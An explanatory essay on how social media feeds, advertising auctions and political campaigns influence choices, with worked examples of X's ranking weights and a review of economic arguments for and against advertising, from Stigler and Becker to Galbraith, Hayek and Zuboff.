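# How feeds, sellers and political campaigns exploit people's openness to influence

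## How feeds, advertisers and campaigns work on people's choices

Several large industries depend on influencing what people look at, buy and believe. Platforms such as Facebook, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter) are free to use and sell advertisers access to their users, so a platform's income grows with the attention it holds. Sellers earn money when people buy, and they encourage purchases through advertising and through the design of the page where the purchase takes place. Political campaigns seek votes and the donations that fund their efforts to win them. Sellers and campaigns often advertise on the same platforms, where a shoe shop and a Senate candidate may bid against each other for one slot in a person's feed.

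WPP Media, one of the big buyers of advertising space, forecast worldwide advertising revenue of $1.3 trillion for 2026, excluding American political advertising, in *This Year Next Year 2026 Midyear Forecast* (2026). By December it had raised its estimate of the year's growth from 8.9 to 11 per cent, according to The Media Leader's *Social video to overtake TV amid ‘radical uncertainty’ in global ad market* (2026). WPP Media classes 83.7 per cent of the 2026 total as digital, or roughly $1.1 trillion, though that includes the online arms of television, radio, newspapers and billboards. The research firm WARC forecasts $394.6 billion for social media alone, and about two thirds of all advertising for social media, search and retailers' own sites together, according to Rijo's *WARC forecasts social media ad spend gains 21.3% to $394.6bn in 2026* (2026). WPP Media estimates that Alphabet (which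 owns Google and YouTube), Meta and Amazon take 57.6 per cent of the market outside China. These figures are all forecasts or estimates. For 2025, a completed year, PPC Land's *US digital ad revenue hits $294.6B in 2025* (2026) reports American digital advertising revenue of $294.6 billion, up 13.9 per cent.

### Choices, beliefs, tastes and habits

Influence can change a person's choices, beliefs, tastes or habits. A shopper who picks up a chocolate bar because the shop stacked it beside the till has made a different choice, and perhaps nothing else has changed. Someone who comes away from an advertisement thinking that a certain toothpaste prevents gum disease has a new belief. A drinker who once disliked bitter beer but enjoys it after a year of drinking it at friends' houses has a new taste. A lasting change of this kind is called a preference shift. A commuter who opens a video app at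 every red signal without deciding to has a habit. An app can also hold someone's attention for a whole evening and leave all four much as they were. Evidence for one of these effects is often poor evidence for another, and people often confuse them in public debate.

A preference is what a person favours over something else. A revealed preference is inferred from what people do, such as clicking or buying. A stated preference is what they say they favour when asked. A reflective preference is what they would endorse after thinking the matter over with the relevant facts, and nobody can observe it directly. A man who watches forty minutes of street fights and says the next morning that he wants fewer of them in his feed has revealed one preference and stated another, but this doesn't settle which he would endorse on reflection. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and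 Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) easily distinguished the posts that draw activity from the posts an ideal feed would put first. But some of their answers concerned what other people ought to see, so a stated preference about a feed may be partly an opinion about public life.

The way options are arranged can also influence people's choices. A nudge is a change in presentation that alters choices without removing options or changing prices much, such as moving the fruit in a canteen to eye level. A dark pattern is an interface design that leads users to choices they would not make if the page presented the options fairly.

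### How a feed ranks posts

A recommender system is the software that selects and orders what each user sees. Most large ones use engagement, meaning recorded activity on the service such as clicks, likes, replies, viewing time and return visits. Engagement optimisation means choosing what to show to maximise predicted engagement. This is easiest to observe on X, because the company publishes much of its code.

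When someone opens X's "For You" feed, the software first looks up their recent activity and the accounts they follow. It then gathers posts it might show, including recent ones from followed accounts and others from strangers (X, 2026). To find the strangers' posts, it turns the user and every available post into lists of numbers and picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's. This step cuts the supply, which Twitter (now X) put at roughly 500 million posts a day in 2023, to a few thousand. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, and anything from accounts the user has blocked.

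Next a neural network estimates, for each remaining post, how likely this particular user is to like it, reply to it, repost it, copy its link, mute its author, report it and so on. The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a close reading of the code X released in August 2026, counts about sixty such predictions. The system multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

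X gives positive weights to actions it takes as a good sign and negative weights to actions such as muting or reporting. After some adjustments, it keeps the 50 highest-scoring posts, and the user sees about 35 of them. Facebook works similarly. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* lists predictions that include how long a person will look at a post and whether they will screenshot it, but it doesn't give the weights.

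*X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Social Media Today, 2026) gives X's weights as of August. Suppose the software is comparing two posts for one user, a guide to repairing a bicycle and an angry political post. If surveyed, she would say she would rather see the guide. The example below uses X's weights with invented probabilities.

| Action | Weight | Guide: probability | Guide: points | Angry post: probability | Angry post: points |
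|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 6% | 0.030 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 10% | 0.500 |
| Repost | 1 | 2% | 0.020 | 3% | 0.030 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.2% | 0.040 | 0.8% | 0.160 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43 | 0.1% | −0.043 | 0.5% | −0.215 |
| Report | −234 | 0% | 0 | 0.03% | −0.070 |
| Score | | | 0.167 | | 0.435 |

The angry post scores much higher than the guide, although the user is less than a third as likely to like it and five times as likely to dismiss it. The chance that she will reply to it adds more to its score than all the guide's positive factors add to the guide's. A later adjustment multiplies the scores of posts from accounts she doesn't follow by 0.75. If this reduced only the angry post's score, that post would still lead by 0.326 to 0.167.

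But a small rise in the predicted chance of a "not interested" tap, from 0.5 to a little over 1.1 per cent, would put the guide ahead. So the formula can account for dislike if the user tends to press the button, but it has no term here for a dislike she would mention only if asked.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights multiply predictions about one viewer, and that no term in the sum counts the likes or reports a post has already received. One report therefore doesn't cancel 468 likes, a claim that arose from the weights of −234 for a report and 0.5 for a like. Rare actions need large weights to affect the score at all. The weights have also changed. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's reading of the successive releases, Mick puts a like at 0.708 and "not interested" at −55.72 by December. Mick also describes new labels that would remove the reply points from posts that fish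 for replies, but could not confirm that X had switched on the final step. With that label, the angry post in the example would score about −0.07 and lose.

And the published formula is only part of the system. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* points out that any leaning towards one sort of content now sits inside the trained model, where a reader of the code cannot see it. (Nor does a sum like this one, which scores posts for the present visit, settle whether a system that optimised over months would gain by changing its users.)

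For politics, real feeds seem to resemble the invented example. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected the top ten posts that Twitter's ranking had chosen for each of 806 users and the ten newest posts from accounts those users followed. They asked the users whether they wanted to see posts like each one. Users valued the political posts chosen by the ranking less than those in the chronological list. Across posts of all kinds, they slightly preferred the ranking's choices, a result that favors the platform and that critics tend to leave out.

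For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues surveyed 715 X users about their personal values and scored the posts in their feeds against the answers. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to rise into the "For You" feed, according to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). Such a post isn't necessarily unwanted, since some people like an argument.

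### How an auction picks the advertisement

Advertisements reach the feed by a similar calculation with money in it. Each time a slot opens, the platform runs an automatic auction among the advertisers who want to reach that user. The highest bid does not simply win. A common rule is:

total value = bid × predicted action rate + quality terms

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for the result it wants, such as a sale. The predicted action rate is the platform's estimate of how likely this user is to produce that result. The quality terms raise or lower the total depending on how users tend to react to the advertisement, for instance by hiding it.

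Suppose a shoe shop bids $20 for a sale, and the platform estimates a 0.5 per cent chance that showing its advertisement will produce one. That makes the bid worth 10 cents per showing. A games company bids $4 for an installation, with an estimated chance of 3 per cent, so its bid is worth 12 cents. If the platform adds 1 cent because users like the shoe advertisement and subtracts 3 cents because they often hide the game's, the shoe shop wins by 11 cents to 9. In auctions that charge only what the winner needed to bid, the shop would owe $16 for a sale instead of $20, because a $16 bid would have tied with the game's.

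The predictions about both posts and advertisements depend on records of people's behaviour. Meta's list of the data it uses for the Facebook feed includes how many seconds a person viewed posts on each topic, which posts they shared in the past 180 days, and roughly how far they live from an event. For advertisements, shops also send platforms records of who visited their sites and who bought something. Campaigns add lists of supporters and, in the United States, voter rolls, which show whether a person voted but not for whom. With this data, campaigns and sellers can send different messages to small groups or individuals, which is called microtargeting.

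This kind of auction finds people who are likely to buy. Some of them would have bought anyway, and the predicted action rate doesn't separate them from the people the advertisement would persuade.

### What a randomised test measures

Most of the disputes concern the incremental effect, which is the outcome with an influence minus the outcome the same people would have had without it. Suppose 4 per cent of the people who see the shoe advertisement buy shoes, against 1 per cent of everyone else. Much of that difference may exist because the platform aimed the advertisement at people who were already looking for shoes. If 3.8 per cent of them would have bought shoes anyway, the advertisement added only 0.2 percentage points. Researchers can't observe the same person both with and without the advertisement, but they can take the people the advertiser wants to reach and choose at random which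 of them see it. If the groups are large, they will be alike on average in everything else, including traits that no one recorded, so the difference between their purchase rates estimates the incremental effect.

Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Random assignment can also show what a feed does to people, whereas the comparison by Milli and colleagues mainly shows what the ranking selects and how people feel just after reading it. But if writers across a platform learn to produce whatever the ranking favours, their posts will fill the chronological feed too, and the experiment won't measure that part of the effect.

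Researchers report effects in two main units. A percentage point is the difference between two percentages. If the share of people who buy a product rises from 3.8 to 4 per cent, that is a rise of 0.2 percentage points, but also a rise of about 5 per cent, which sounds far more impressive. Among ten million people it means 20,000 extra buyers, so a small effect can still be profitable. For outcomes on a scale, such as a rating or an attitude, the usual unit is the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely answers spread around the average. In the Twitter audit, the drop in how much users valued the ranking's political posts was 0.18 SD. On a bell-shaped scale, that would take a person from the middle of the group to about the 43rd percentile. The gain for posts of all kinds was 0.06 SD, enough to move someone from the middle to the 52nd percentile. These percentiles are a rough guide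 because users had only three possible answers (yes, indifferent, no).

### Three views of the trade

Defenders of these businesses say that advertising and personalised feeds mostly help people find things they already want. Critics reply that firms create many of those wants and profit from weaknesses such as impatience and anger. Sceptics think both sides overrate how well the techniques work, because sellers charge for them and critics fear them.

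## The view that advertising and personalised feeds serve people's own wants

Defenders of advertising usually start from how little buyers know. Someone who needs a washing machine doesn't know which shops stock one, what each shop charges or which models break down, and finding out takes time. An advertisement with a price and an address saves some of that time. It also puts pressure on expensive shops to charge less, because buyers who can easily compare prices will go elsewhere. In *The Economics of Information*, Stigler (1961) complained that economists were hostile to advertising even though the industry produces information.

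Many advertisements contain no such facts, however. A soft-drink commercial may show only young people on a beach. The economist Phillip Nelson argued in 1974 that even these advertisements help buyers. He separated search goods, such as a chair, whose quality people can judge before they pay, from experience goods, such as a biscuit, which they can judge only by using them. With an experience good, the fact that a firm advertises at all is a clue to quality, because advertising pays best for firms whose customers come back.

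Suppose a biscuit maker spends $2 on advertising for each person who tries a packet, and earns 50 cents a packet. If the biscuits are good and the average person who tries them buys ten packets, the maker gains $3 per person after paying for the advertising. If they are bad and the average person buys one, it loses $1.50. Only the maker of good biscuits can afford to keep advertising, so a shopper who picks the advertised packet will tend to get good biscuits, even if she never thinks about why. Nelson added that firms try to aim their advertising at the people who value the product most, so advertising also matches goods to buyers. Platforms make the same claim about targeted advertising.

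Richard Schmalensee, another economist, pointed out in 1978 that bad goods may be cheaper to make. If the bad biscuits earn $2.50 a packet, one sale covers the advertising, so the advertising is no longer a clue to quality. Nelson's argument therefore works best for cheap things that people buy repeatedly, and much less well for a miracle cure that each customer buys once.

### Fixed tastes

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, took on the more ambitious task of explaining advertising without supposing that it changes tastes at all. They were answering John Kenneth Galbraith, who held that its main function is to create desires. In their account people want a few basic things, such as prestige or health, and produce them at home from the goods they buy. In the simplest case:

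Z = g(A) × x

Here x is the quantity of the good, A is the advertising for it, g(A) is how much of the basic thing the household believes each unit of the good provides, and Z is the total. If a $100 necklace provides 10 units of prestige, each unit costs $10. If advertising raises that to 20 units, each costs $5. The buyer wants prestige as much as before, but the necklace has become a cheaper way to get it. Stigler and Becker therefore describe the change as a fall in price, where Galbraith would call it a new desire.

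They say the household may believe this "correctly or incorrectly". A necklace is prestigious if enough people believe it is, but believing that a toothpaste prevents gum disease doesn't make it true. If the belief is false, the buyer has wasted her money, even though her purchase still fits the theory. Fixed tastes therefore aren't enough to show that advertising serves people.

### Becker and Murphy's model

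Gary Becker returned to the problem with Kevin Murphy, a colleague at the University of Chicago. Becker and Murphy (1993), in *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad*, count the advertisement itself among the things a person consumes. Her utility, meaning how well off she is by her own standards, is

U = U(x, a, y)

where x is the amount of the advertised good, a is the amount of advertising for it and y is everything else. The central assumption is that

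∂²U/∂x∂a > 0

On this view, the more advertising a consumer sees for a good, the more she values an extra unit of it. Economists call the advertising and the good complements. In Chicago Booth's *Accounting for Tastes*, Murphy gives the example that going to the cinema makes people want popcorn, yet nobody concludes that the film has changed their tastes.

The model leaves open whether she likes the advertising. If ∂U/∂a is positive, the advertisement is a "good" that she would pay to see. If it is negative, it is a "bad" that someone would have to pay her to sit through. Either kind can raise sales. The following formula, with invented numbers, shows how:

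U = y + (10 + a)x − x² − ka

Each advertisement causes her k dollars' worth of annoyance. An extra unit of the good is worth 10 + a − 2x dollars to her, and she buys until that equals the price. Her net gain is the value of what she buys, minus what she pays and minus the annoyance.

| Case | Price | Units bought | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advertisements | $4 | 3 | $9 |
| Two advertisements, k = 1 | $4 | 4 | $14 |
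| Two advertisements, k = 5 | $4 | 4 | $6 |
| Two advertisements, k = 1, and the seller raises the price | $6 | 3 | $7 |

The formula is the same in every row, so her tastes are fixed and the gains are comparable. If advertising changed the formula, her gain would depend on whether we measured it by her old tastes or her new ones, and there would be no obvious way to choose. But even with fixed tastes, we can't tell from her purchases whether the advertising did her any good. She buys four units in both the second and third rows, but is $5 better off in one and $3 worse off in the other.

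There can therefore be too little advertising as well as too much. When people enjoy an advertisement that doesn't raise the product's price, the seller gets only part of the benefit, so it advertises less than would be best for everyone. Television viewers who dislike the commercials at least get the programme. Becker preferred to say that programmes compensate viewers for the advertising, whereas most people would say that advertising pays for the programmes. But someone who walks past an ugly billboard gets nothing in return. The advertiser doesn't have to compensate her, so it puts up too many billboards, for the same reason that factories produce too much smoke.

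Becker and Murphy think television and radio commercials tend to lower viewers' utility. According to Chicago Booth, they compare many advertisements to divorce and unemployment, which also make people miserable and lead them to buy more alcohol. Critics of advertising say much the same, but Becker and Murphy disagree with them about consent, because in their model viewers accept the commercials for the sake of the programme. That is a reasonable description only of viewers who know roughly what the commercials will do to them.

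### What platforms infer from use

Platforms apply similar reasoning to the feed. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, set it out in February 2026 before a Los Angeles jury, in a case brought by a young woman who says Instagram and YouTube addicted her as a child. *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (Daily Journal, 2026) reports that he called time spent a "proxy" for whether people find the service valuable, and said he assumes people do more of what is useful to them. This is an argument from revealed preference. He also said he had stopped giving teams targets for time. In a deposition for a separate case in New Mexico, he admitted that time spent had been one of the main goals until about 2017 (Fortune, 2026). The woman's lawyer showed the jury internal "milestones" in which daily use of Instagram rose from 40 minutes per person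 in 2023 to 46 in 2026.

The same lawyer asked whether people might also do more of something because they are addicted to it. Zuckerberg agreed that this can be true but didn't think it applied here. Addiction is the obvious difficulty with the argument, because usage records look the same whether or not people are addicted.

The argument that personalisation shows people what is relevant to them is stronger. At two seconds a post, a single day's posts on Twitter in 2023 would have taken more than thirty years to read, so some selection is necessary. A chronological feed also selects posts, but in the survey by Milli and colleagues it did slightly worse than the ranked feed overall, though better on politics. Personalisation also lets a beekeeper find other beekeepers without knowing their names.

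Defenders also say that advertising keeps these services free. Researchers can estimate what such a service is worth to people by offering them money to give it up. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, did this with 53,083 Facebook users in 13 countries in the spring of 2022. They offered each person a random sum between $5 and $100 to stay off Facebook for a month. They told everyone beforehand that a few of those who accepted, chosen at random, would really get the offer, which gave people a reason to answer honestly.

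The median user wanted about $31 to give up Facebook for a month. In the United States the figure was $49, close to the $48 that Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers found in an earlier survey, while another American study put it at $100. Facebook then earned $3.18 a month from each user worldwide, and about $16 in the United States and Canada. By these figures, people value the service at several times what advertisers pay to reach them.

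The study also tested whether advertising makes the service worse. Since 2013 Facebook has kept a random 0.5 per cent of its users free of advertisements in their feeds. These people wanted $31.95 to give up Facebook for a month, and people who saw advertisements as usual wanted $31.04, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Either users hardly mind the advertisements or they get something from them, such as finding products, that makes up for the nuisance. Five of the seven authors worked for Meta during the research, but the random assignment and large sample make this the best evidence for the view.

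The price people ask for giving up Facebook for a month is weaker evidence of what the feed is worth to them on reflection. A smoker would also want money to go a month without cigarettes. Of the 381 people who were later sent the offer they had said they would take, 170 accepted and only 113 lasted the month. Some probably never saw the email. Others may have found that they valued Facebook more than they had thought, or that they couldn't stay away, and the numbers don't show which. Each person was also setting a price for a month off Facebook while their friends stayed on it. Someone might want $31 for that and still prefer that nobody used Facebook.

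People who spent more time on Facebook asked for more money to leave it, as Zuckerberg's proxy would suggest. But users without advertisements spent about 10 per cent more time there than users with them, and didn't value it detectably more. The experiment could reliably detect only differences in value of about 10 per cent or more, so the value they placed on Facebook may have risen as much as their time there, or not at all.

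### Campaigns as a service to voters

The political version of this view also starts from people's lack of information. One vote almost never decides an election, so a busy person has little reason to spend an evening comparing candidates for the county water board. Candidates have a strong incentive to inform her. They tell her that the election is happening, what they promise and what is wrong with their opponents, who respond by doing the same. Nelson's point about repeat customers roughly applies here too, since a party that wants to win again has reason to protect its reputation.

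Much campaigning helps people act on preferences they already have, rather than trying to change their minds. A volunteer might remind a supporter that the polls close at eight and offer her a lift. Microtargeting can be defended in the same way, because tenants hear about rents and farmers hear about irrigation, and neither group gets material meant for the other. Defenders also say that contact with voters is part of democracy itself. Candidates who knock on doors have to hear complaints and make promises in front of witnesses, and discouraging this would leave voters with whatever incumbents and newspapers chose to tell them.

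The comparison with shopping fails in some respects. A buyer who dislikes the biscuits can switch next week, but a voter may wait six years to replace a senator, and she has to live with the winner even if she voted for someone else. Opponents can't answer a false message they never see, which makes narrow targeting less like open competition. A campaign also has no reason to remind the other side's supporters to vote. Even Econlib, in a general defence of commercial advertising, says only that the information in it is no worse than what political campaigns and used-car advertisements offer.

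### Testing the view

The main objection is that a theory may be impossible to test if it can describe any response to advertising as people getting what they want. Stigler and Becker apply theirs even to heroin addiction. They argue that an addict's tastes stay the same, and that he uses more heroin because past use has made euphoria harder to produce. On this account, if he foresaw all this, he is better off than if someone had stopped him. Stigler and Becker admit that their thesis can't be proved directly, and ask economists to judge it by how much it explains.

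Becker and Murphy's model does better, because it makes a testable prediction. If advertisements and products are complements, watching a product's advertisements should make people buy more of it, and buying more of it should make them more willing to watch its advertisements. Tuchman, Nair and Gardete (2015), in *Complementarities in Consumption and the Consumer Demand for Advertising*, tested this with records of over 100,000 purchases in one category of packaged goods, and of how much of each commercial the same households watched before changing the channel. A brand's fans might buy it and watch its commercials even if neither affected the other. So they looked at what happened after households had met low prices for a brand, which lead people to buy more of it whether or not they are fans. They found effects in both directions. Simmons (2018) quotes Nair's conclusion that the approach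 "offers a more positive view of advertising."

The result is good evidence that people partly choose the advertising they watch, but weaker evidence that it benefits them. If a commercial had changed someone's tastes, they might also buy the brand and then enjoy seeing it on television. The positive view also assumes that people skip commercials they don't value, but a commercial that plays while the viewer makes tea counts as watched.

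The claim that influence serves people is easier to test than the claim that tastes never change. It would weaken the claim if heavily advertised experience goods were no better than unadvertised ones at the same price, or if people shown targeted advertisements paid more for similar products than people who searched for themselves. In politics, it would count against the claim if voters whom campaigns had contacted knew no more about the candidates than other voters, or believed more falsehoods about them. For feeds, evidence that users regret much of their use would count against it. So would a finding that people who had spent a month without Facebook wanted much less than $31 to give it up for another month, since that would suggest that part of the original price was due to habit.

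## The view that firms create wants and exploit weaknesses

Critics say that sellers make people want things they wouldn't otherwise want, and that they profit from mistakes people predictably make. These are separate complaints. A hotel website that hides a fee until the last page exploits a weakness without creating a want. An advertisement can also give someone a lasting taste for perfume without causing her to make a mistake.

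### The dependence effect

Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, argued that people's desire for more goods is a reason to produce more only if production doesn't create that desire. He was replying to economists of the 1950s, who generally thought a country was better off if it produced more, because people still wanted more. He imagined a man in whom demons stir up a passion each morning, sometimes for silk shirts and sometimes for kitchenware. It would be right to help him find the goods. But he might ask whether he needed "more goods or fewer demons" if he had bred the demons himself and satisfying each passion only made them stir up more.

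Galbraith argued that wants depend on production in two ways, which he called the dependence effect. When one family buys a new car, the neighbours start to want one, and manufacturers also create desires directly through advertising. His formal conclusion was that economists can no longer assume that people are better off when production is higher. If a company spends money to make people want a cereal and they then buy it, the purchase is weak evidence that they are better off than if the company had neither created the want nor satisfied it. He also drew the bolder conclusion that such wants can't be urgent, since a hungry man doesn't need advertising to make him want food.

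Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, disputed the bolder conclusion that a want is unimportant if it doesn't originate with the person who has it. He argued that people are probably born wanting only food, shelter and sex, and learn to want everything else from those around them. Nobody wanted novels before someone wrote them, and Hayek's own taste for Jane Austen didn't originate with him. If such wants were unimportant, he argued, all art would be nearly worthless.

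The example of novelists, who create the wants that their books satisfy, refutes Galbraith's claim as a general rule. It is a weaker reply when a seller creates a want in order to sell. Hayek's example of deliberate want creation is a teacher who gives pupils a taste for poetry. She earns nothing extra when they buy poems, and she would presumably stop if she thought poetry did them no good. A deodorant maker gains from people's worry about sweat whether or not the worry does them any good.

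Hayek had a separate answer about sellers. Each producer is only one influence among many, and buyers can choose between rivals, so no producer can "determine" what people want. He conceded that if one could, Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity. But an advertisement that makes only one viewer in fifty want a product doesn't determine what people want, and that viewer's purchase is still the kind of weak evidence Galbraith had in mind. Rivals also don't always cancel out each other's influence. Deodorant makers compete over brands, but they all gain if people worry about sweat, and hardly anyone earns money by reassuring them.

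Hayek's argument was stronger on the economic implications. Galbraith thought the urgent need was for more public services, not more private goods. But someone persuaded by advertisers to buy a sports car may still need a dentist. Although the dependence effect is a reason to doubt that purchases measure welfare, it doesn't show that people already have enough.

### Judging by old tastes and by new ones

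Becker and Murphy kept tastes fixed, so they did not have to choose whether to judge advertising by people's old tastes or their new ones. Dixit and Norman used both standards in *Advertising and Welfare* (1976), a working paper that became a journal article in 1978. They compared what people bought before and after the advertising, judging both purchases first by the old tastes and then by the new ones. They also counted the seller's profits as a benefit.

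Suppose only one firm sells deodorant. A household values its first can of the year at $9.50 and each further can at $1 less than the one before, so at a price of $6 it buys four. An advertising campaign then raises the household's value for every can by $2. The firm raises the price to $7, and the household buys five. Each can costs $2 to make, and the campaign costs $8 per household.

| | Four cans at $6 | Five cans at $7 | Change |
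|---|---|---|---|
| Household's gain, by old tastes | $8.00 | $2.50 | −$5.50 |
| Household's gain, by new tastes | $16.00 | $12.50 | −$3.50 |
| Firm's profit | $16.00 | $17.00 | +$1.00 |
| Total, by old tastes | $24.00 | $19.50 | −$4.50 |
| Total, by new tastes | $32.00 | $29.50 | −$2.50 |

The household's gain is the value of the cans minus what it pays for them. The campaign is profitable for the firm, but the household and the firm together lose by either standard, because $4 of the firm's extra revenue comes from charging a dollar more for each of the four cans the household was already buying. That $4 only moves from the household to the firm, but the firm counts it as a return on its advertising and so advertises too much. Some advertising can still be worthwhile, since both totals would have risen if the campaign had cost $3. With several firms, the excess tends to be greater because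 they also advertise to take each other's customers.

The argument for a single seller assumes that advertising raises the price. Bagwell (2003) surveyed the field in *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* and called the evidence for that mixed. The assumption does seem to hold for crisps. Dubois, Griffith and O'Connell (2016) estimated how advertisements affect shoppers' choices, simulated a ban on them, and found that firms would respond by cutting prices, which would undo part of the health benefit.

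Fisher and McGowan (1979) objected to the comparison. As Bagwell explains their argument, advertising may give buyers something real, such as prestige. We should then compare the household before the campaign, with old tastes and four cans, to the household after it, with new tastes and five. Its gain rises from $8 to $12.50, so the campaign looks like a success. This comparison counts the extra $2 of value on each of the first four cans, which Dixit and Norman deliberately left out.

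Whether that $8 is a benefit depends on how the advertising worked. The household will pay $2 more for a can either because having it has become more pleasant or because going without it has become worse, and sales figures can't show which. If the campaign made deodorant a small luxury, Fisher and McGowan are right to count the $8. If it made people ashamed of their sweat, the can only relieves a discomfort that the campaign caused, as with Galbraith's demons. Dixit and Norman's figures may then be too favorable to the firm, because they also leave out the shame.

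Shapiro (1980), in *Advertising and Welfare*, found a flaw in Dixit and Norman's argument that appears when there is more than one buyer. Suppose the campaign makes hikers want deodorant more than office workers do. Judged by the new tastes, moving some of the cans sold before the campaign to hikers is a gain that Dixit and Norman miss, but judged by the old tastes it is a further loss. So their result is secure only if the old tastes are the right standard.

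### Why competition may not protect buyers

A seller can also profit from buyers' mistakes without changing their tastes. In *Taking Behavioralism Seriously*, Hanson and Kysar (1999) used the term "market manipulation" for cases where sellers exploit predictable errors of judgement to change how buyers see a product. A familiar example is pricing something at $9.99 because people read it as nearer to $9 than to $10.

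Legal scholars interested in dangerous products disagreed about whether buyers overestimate or underestimate risks. Hanson and Kysar thought psychology couldn't settle this, because some biases make products look safer and others make them look more dangerous, but they argued that manufacturers would use the ones that make a product look safer. A manufacturer needn't know any psychology to do this. Firms try out labels, prices and slogans and keep whatever sells. Those that happen on a useful bias take business from those that don't, until the surviving firms behave as if they had studied the research.

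Akerlof and Shiller, both Nobel laureates in economics, extended the argument to markets in general in *Phishing for Phools* (2015). They define phishing as getting people to do what is in the phisherman's interest but not in their own. Akerlof told the IMF (2015) that the idea grew out of a conversation with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman about equilibrium, the economists' principle that someone will take any available profit. This principle implies that if a business can profit from people's weaknesses, some business will.

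An honest rival can fail to win customers by exposing the trick, as the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson showed in 2006. Suppose people need a video-editing app for one month, and supplying it costs $10 per customer. An honest seller charges $10. A rival charges $4 but renews the subscription for another $12 unless the customer cancels, and half of them forget. If the unused month costs nothing to supply, the rival collects an average of $10 per customer and also breaks even. Forgetful customers pay $16, while attentive ones pay $4.

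Now the honest seller pays for advertisements that warn people about the renewal. People who heed the warning sign up with the rival, cancel in time and pay $4, while those who ignore it sign up with the rival anyway. The honest seller gains no customers from the warning, so it must copy the rival or close. Competition has eliminated the extra profit but not the trap, and forgetful customers now pay for the attentive customers' discount. *Phorced to phish*, a game-theoretic analysis, also finds that phishing can benefit some consumers.

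Competition would protect customers from the trap if people who understood it couldn't profit from it. If nobody could cancel, an informed customer would compare $16 with $10 and choose the honest seller. Competition also works better when buyers notice the loss and shop again soon, as with Nelson's biscuits. And the people who are deceived have to be the ones who choose the supplier. Akerlof's example is the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crisis. Issuers of securities could switch agencies if they got a low rating, so competition rewarded generous ratings, while the investors who relied on those ratings had no say in which agency was used.

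Without these conditions, the argument implies more exploitation than actually occurs. Hanson and Kysar wrote that only firms that exploit biases will survive, although many shops survive with plain prices and easy refunds. In a review of *Phishing for Phools* for Econlib, the economist Arnold Kling argued that if the theory were right without qualification, it would be wise to buy nothing. He added that competition, social norms and regulation protect people in many markets. Hanson and Kysar's companion article (1999) collects evidence from petrol stations, supermarkets and above all cigarette makers, but this evidence shows that firms try to exploit biases more clearly than it shows how often they succeed.

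### Finding one person's weakness

A shop that ends its prices in 99 cents uses the same tactic on every customer. In *Digital Market Manipulation*, Calo (2014) argued that companies with detailed records can look for the tactics that work on a particular person and reach her when they work best. He called market manipulation "nudging for profit" and expected data to make it personal.

Much of this was a forecast, and some examples are stronger than others. The retailer Target apparently worked out from purchase records which customers were pregnant and sent them advertisements for baby products. Marketing researchers reported that women feel less attractive on Monday mornings and advised companies to sell them beauty products in such "prime vulnerability moments", but feeling less attractive doesn't necessarily mean they buy more. Calo's most vivid case, a doughnut shop that texts a dieter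 when he is least able to resist, is hypothetical. It drew on research suggesting that willpower runs down with use. In 2016, Martin Hagger, Nikos Chatzisarantis and colleagues repeated a standard test of that idea in 23 laboratories and found an effect close to zero.

Still, a company doesn't need a correct theory of willpower to find people's weak moments. If someone buys most readily when she is tired, software trained on her past purchases could learn to show her more advertisements late at night, even if nobody at the company has thought about tiredness. This is the process of trial and survival that Hanson and Kysar describe, but much faster and applied to one person at a time. It is a reasonable inference, but a late-night purchase may also just mean that she was busy all day.

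### Prediction and behaviour modification

Shoshana Zuboff made the most sweeping version of the digital argument in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). She holds that companies such as Google collect far more data about people than they need to run their services, use the surplus to predict what people will do, and sell the predictions. She argues that they then start shaping behaviour, because the surest way to predict it is to cause it. In a review titled *Shoshana Zuboff’s The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, Morgan (2019) considers this theory of behaviour modification the core of the book.

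The collection of user data is well documented. According to The Nation's *At the Frontiers of Surveillance Capitalism*, Google at first matched advertisements only to search queries, and used its records of clicks, locations and time spent on pages to improve the service. In 2003 it filed a patent on generating information about users for targeted advertising. Some attempts to change users' behaviour are also documented. In 2012 Facebook altered the emotional content of the feeds of 689,003 users to see whether this would change their moods, and the users then used roughly one fewer emotional word per thousand.

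The claim that platforms control people's behaviour is an inference from their ability to predict it. A platform can earn a lot by predicting purchases without causing any, as when a shoe shop pays to reach people who would have bought anyway. Google's income therefore shows that advertisers value its predictions, but it would be much the same if the advertisements had very little effect on what people bought. Breckenridge (2020) contrasts Zuboff's book with Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, which presents new evidence in every chapter.

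### Evidence that would count against the view

Hanson and Kysar expected sellers to exploit even biases that psychologists haven't discovered. Critics who accept this can describe any successful sales technique as the exploitation of some bias, just as Stigler and Becker could describe any purchase as the satisfaction of a fixed taste. To be testable, the view needs narrower claims.

If advertising creates wants, people should buy more deodorant in total when all the makers advertise more. If they only switch brands, the advertising has redirected a want they already had. The complaint would also be weaker if people who acquired a taste from advertising still endorsed that taste after learning where it came from.

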